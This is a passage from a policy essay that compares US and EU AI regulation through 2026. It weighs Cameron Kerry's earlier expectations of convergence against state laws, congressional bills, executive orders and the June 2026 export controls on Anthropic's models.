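The state laws are the best evidence that binding US and EU rules have moved closer. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to writing a safety framework, so signatories such as Anthropic and OpenAI can use much of the same work in the EU and California. But California mostly requires developers to publish their own framework and follow it, while the European Commission can decide that a framework isn't good enough. Neither state law applies to the maker of the CV screener, because it doesn't develop frontier models.

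The state laws may also not last. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Only a court or Congress can override a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week.

For a while Congress seemed likely to help the president. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. It would have set uniform national rules for audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules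 for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

By 4 December there were three stronger proposals, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act, now led by the Democrat Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

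None of these bills is law, and passing one wouldn't necessarily bring American rules into line with Europe's. The AI Act doesn't require a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, so the MONITOR Act would be stricter than the EU law on that point. All three bills focus on advanced models and would leave the AI Act's long list of high-risk uses, including hiring, without a federal counterpart.

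The administration's own measures in 2026 did not amount to a law either. The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), officials had reportedly wanted a 90-day period, but companies lobbied against it.

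On 12 June the US government did use compulsion, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, officials worried that people could get around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said other models could do similar things. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The government allowed it to release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June.

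For those 18 days, the US controlled two AI models more tightly than the EU had ever controlled any. But the order was based on national security and concerned who could use the models. It set no standard for other developers, whereas the AI Act sets the same duties for every developer in a category. Chatham House concluded that the US was regulating powerful AI "in a way that it previously indicated it wouldn't", and called the approach volatile. Both governments fear what such models can do, but a company can't use the same work to comply with a published law and an order that comes without advance notice.

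The White House accord of 29 September 2026 looks more like the European rules on paper. Six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) promised internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves.

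### Bodies for testing and cooperation

At the end of 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, and the European Commission's AI Office could both examine advanced models. Both belonged to the international network of safety institutes, whose November meeting the US hosted in San Francisco. Although the network's members had not agreed to accept each other's results, they planned to compare methods and test models together.

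In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models, but the department also told it to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. Many in the administration would describe the law that the EU's AI Office enforces as that kind of regulation. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Scientists can still compare tests through the network, but the US and EU now want different things from the results.

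The June 2026 order made cooperation harder because it gave the decisive tests to the NSA, which keeps them classified. The administration finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The reviews may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls them a de facto licensing system, and any developer that saw what happened to Anthropic in June had good reason to cooperate with the reviews.

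According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days when the export controls arrived. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", Bracy reported. The Commission had already proposed measures that month to strengthen Europe's own chips, cloud services and AI. The episode gave Europeans another reason to want independence from American technology, which is a different aim from agreeing on common rules.

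The AI Act allows for closer cooperation. The EU can authorise testing bodies in another country to check high-risk systems if it first reaches an agreement with that country. The US and the EU have had a mutual recognition agreement for some other products, such as telecoms equipment, since the late 1990s, but they have none for AI.

The two governments might even come into conflict over frontier models. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the Commission could demand access to a model under the AI Act, and Washington could tell the developer to refuse.

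## What has Kerry said since 2025, and what explains the gap?

Since 2025 Kerry has written less about bringing US and EU rules together and more about how countries can cooperate while their rules differ. He hasn't renounced his earlier expectation, but in his articles of February 2025, July 2026 and August 2026 he neither says it was wrong nor checks it against what happened. He and his co-authors still think needless differences between rules are costly, but they seem to expect less from governments than they did in 2021.

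### A network that can lose a member

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, Kerry published *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) with Joshua Meltzer, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD official. They argued against creating a single world body to govern AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both called for one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and his co-authors preferred the existing mix of forums, such as the G7, the OECD, standards organisations and safety institutes, which they compared to the internet, where data can take another route if one hub fails.

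Their main example is a set of AI principles that developed without a central authority having to organise the process. Japan proposed a study of AI in the G7 in 2016, the OECD turned the work into principles in 2019, and the G20 then drew on them.

On regulation, the article narrows the earlier expectation. The four authors still want governments to avoid unnecessary divergence, because it raises costs and lets companies seek out the weakest rules. But they accept that domestic regulation leaves "greater room for divergence" than work on AI safety, since each government fits its rules to its own laws and values. They describe the AI Act and the more flexible NIST framework without suggesting that either will move towards the other. They see technical standards as perhaps the most advanced work on interoperability, partly because standards can bridge differences between legal systems. The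 main international committee on AI standards has members from 59 countries, more countries than belong to the OECD.

The article doesn't discuss the revocation of Biden's order. It cites news reports from 27 January about the Chinese company DeepSeek, so it was still being updated a week after the revocation.

They also claim that a network offers "agility against setbacks or failures at any single point". The United States tested this claim within days, when it declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. It later boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and in January 2026 Trump ordered it to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies.

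Most of the forums that matter for AI kept going, so Kerry and his co-authors were largely right that the meetings would continue. The network of safety institutes still includes both the US and the EU, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). The network's members met in Seoul in 2026 to compare tools for testing models and discuss the difficulties of evaluating AI agents. The reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct was also updated in May 2026, although the G7 leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima process in their texts the following month.

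They were less right about what the meetings could achieve without American support. An internet hub in Frankfurt can replace one that fails in London, but no other country can pass an American law, and an evaluator who loses access to an American model can't get the same model from Japan. When Washington restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the order reportedly reached AISI while it was evaluating them, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*.

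Two details in the February 2025 article suggest that the network it describes is not very much like the internet, because one hub, the US, is so large. Kerry and colleagues write that no broad agreement on military AI is possible unless the US and China agree first. They also cite an estimate of $763 billion for total American investment in AI, compared with $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany together.

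### Sovereignty and the Snowden leaks

A year later, the forum's attention had moved from rules to countries' dependence on others for AI. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) asked how far a country can control the AI it relies on, and concluded that almost no country can produce everything it needs, from minerals and chips to data and models. They recommended "managed interdependence", which means identifying where a country depends on others, finding more than one supplier and using common standards so that it can switch between them.

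The sovereignty report's table of dependencies includes regulation as one entry among many. It lists differing rules as a source of cost and fragmentation, much as it lists scarce minerals and chip bottlenecks, and the report recommends international coordination "where feasible". In 2021, aligning the rules was one of the forum's main aims. The sovereignty report cites that earlier work on the economics of AI for the point that AI research benefits from scale and from collaboration across borders.

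Tanner and colleagues describe Washington as taking a "more antagonistic posture" towards international bodies than in Trump's first term, when American officials helped shape the OECD's AI principles. They think this could reduce US influence over international rules and give other countries another reason to build their own AI.

Most of their advice to the EU is about industry and supplies, such as which countries could provide raw materials, where to build data centres and how to keep talented engineers. On the AI Act, they wanted interim guidance on high-risk systems until the European standards were ready, and companies that followed it would be presumed to comply. They also wanted any delay to have a fixed end date. The Commission had proposed a flexible date with an upper limit, but EU lawmakers later set fixed dates. This advice would help American companies that sell in the EU, but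 it would not bring American law closer to Europe's. They do suggest that the EU work with the US on data flows and on customers' dependence on particular cloud providers, though they admit that this may sound optimistic.

In July 2026, Kerry published his most personal piece, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). It compared the restrictions on Anthropic to the Snowden affair. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013 when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked files about American surveillance. One early news report wrongly claimed that the NSA was tapping directly into the servers of American internet companies. President Obama then reassured Americans that the surveillance programme didn't apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries.

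European customers began looking for alternatives to American technology, and Kerry pressed the White House to consider the commercial damage as well as national security. The US government declassified documents, sent diplomats to repair relations and adopted new safeguards, but distrust lasted. The EU's highest court has struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the US and is now considering a challenge to the current one.

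Kerry's comparison explains well how Washington can lose foreign customers by treating them as a threat. He uses it mainly to argue for transparency and trust. But the data-transfer cases also show that presidential safeguards may not settle a dispute about what American law allows, which matters more for convergence.

Kerry describes the administration's recent AI policy as "haphazard lurches" and calls on Congress to legislate. He argues that Congress should begin with a review process for the most advanced models, then require reasonable care from anyone who develops or uses AI that could materially affect people. Reasonable care would include risk assessments, monitoring and accountability within companies. He also wants transparency rules and a privacy law.

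Such a law would probably cover the CV screener, unlike the main bills before Congress in December 2026. Kerry's emphasis has also changed. In 2023 he saw advantages in a voluntary framework, though he already hoped it would help build support for legislation. In 2026 he called fears that binding requirements would hold back AI "overblown" and argued that foreigners need to be able to trust American AI before they will buy it. He didn't argue that American law should match the EU's or predict that Congress would act.

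By the summer of 2026, Kerry and his colleagues were describing separate approaches to AI governance. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, published in July, is about ways to understand an "increasingly fragmented" field. In August, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported on a forum dialogue from the previous month in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They mentioned both the voluntary American order of June 2026 and the EU's 16-month delay to its high-risk rules, but didn't ask whether the two were converging.

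The participants did see convergence on which risks matter, including lost jobs, biosecurity and threats to people's autonomy. They were more worried about how governments collect evidence. If each country reports AI incidents differently, nobody can compare the results properly. California and New York have already worked together on defining an AI incident, so there is some practical alignment between American states. The August piece proposed model evaluation as a subject for future dialogues, and *How are countries evaluating AI models?* followed in October.

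### Why didn't the rules come together?

The 2024 election is the most obvious explanation for the gap. Within a month of taking office, Trump had revoked Biden's order and Vance had told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", as the Atlantic Council recounts. American officials had been working with the EU on shared terms and tests before the election, but their successors publicly attacked European regulation.

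But other governments were also becoming less keen on regulating AI. The UK's Labour government also declined to sign the Paris declaration, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, called for "innovation and acceleration", and the EU later postponed its own high-risk rules. Congress had not passed anything like the AI Act even when Democrats controlled both houses in 2021 and 2022. If Trump had lost, Biden's order would probably have survived and the meetings would have been friendlier, but it is much harder to believe that the US would now have binding rules for hiring software.

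Biden's reliance on executive orders helps explain why so much changed so quickly. He had imposed reporting duties on developers of large models by executive order, and Trump ended them without needing Congress. The federal definition of AI, which Congress had put into a statute, is still in place. In Europe, even a delay needed the approval of both the Parliament and the Council.

This can't be the whole explanation, because even if the order had lasted, it would have placed no duties on the maker of the CV screener. Trump's officials also kept some things they could have abolished, including NIST's framework, the government's testing centre and some of the rules on how agencies use AI.

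A third possibility is that the two sides used the same words for different kinds of law. This best explains the gap in binding duties, because that gap existed before the election. By the end of 2024, both governments described their approach as risk-based, but in the EU this meant a binding law, while for a private American employer it mostly meant a voluntary framework.

Kerry and his co-authors warned in 2021 that governments did not yet agree on how to classify risks, so it would be unfair to conclude that the shared vocabulary fooled him. Common terms can also lead to similar laws when a legislature wants them. Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in 2024, and Tanner and colleagues note that South Korea's AI Basic Act follows the EU's risk-based approach. Federal policymakers had the same vocabulary, but there was never a majority in Congress for using it to pass a similar law.

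Finally, there may be less of a gap to explain, because Kerry was giving advice, not making forecasts. Brookings says the forum's purpose is to find opportunities for cooperation and turn them into practical recommendations. In February 2025 Kerry and colleagues described their 2021 report as having identified areas for governments to focus on. The forum's agenda has also followed what officials needed at the time. Brookings lists an October 2022 dialogue on how companies would show compliance with the AI Act and a July 2025 dialogue on sovereign AI. Advisers often move to new topics like this without going back to check their earlier expectations, as a forecaster would be expected to do.

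That defence covers most of what Kerry wrote, but not the 2020 statement that transatlantic cooperation "will be a model for global convergence". It also doesn't excuse the judgements of feasibility, because an official with limited time who read that agreement was achievable in the short term had a reason to prioritise it. If those judgements were too optimistic, they made the advice worse. Participants in the forum seem to have understood that progress mattered, because they reviewed what had become of the 2021 recommendations at a dialogue in December 2022. Kerry's articles since 2025 contain no similar public review.

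These explanations are largely compatible. Different legal traditions and the lack of a majority in Congress kept binding US and EU rules from converging, and the election then ended much of the alignment that depended on presidential decisions. Kerry's role as an advocate explains why he was in places more optimistic than the evidence justified, but it has little to do with why the laws differ.

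### What others made of it

In 2021 Ulrike Franke warned in *Artificial divide*, a paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations, that Europe and America could clash over AI. Kerry and his co-authors had seen part of this danger. In their 2020 submission to the Commission, they expressed concern about Europe's talk of technological sovereignty, which they treated as a reason to cooperate quickly. Franke's warning has proved a better description of 2025 and 2026, although one of the sharpest disputes has been about access to American models, which hardly figured in the regulatory debates of 2021.

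Others now see more convergence than people usually assume, a view associated with a June 2026 conference at George Washington University. This view has some merit for the most advanced models. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI site, describes the EU and the US as using different policy tools while a consensus emerges that current tests are inadequate. Tests often fail to predict how a model will perform in real use, so regulators in Brussels and Washington both need better ones. They could develop these together without agreeing on what should happen to a model that fails. The case for convergence is much weaker for ordinary high-risk uses such as hiring, where the US federal government has no law comparable to the EU's.

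The political scientist Ben Crum argued in 2025 that the AI Act is best understood as one experiment among several. If he is right, differences between American and European rules may be useful, because each government can learn from the other's mistakes. Kerry has some sympathy with this idea. He said in 2021 that a degree of national experimentation is helpful, and in 2025 he and his co-authors welcomed the "natural experiments" that overlapping efforts create. But the EU's rules for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether they reduce discrimination or mainly add paperwork.
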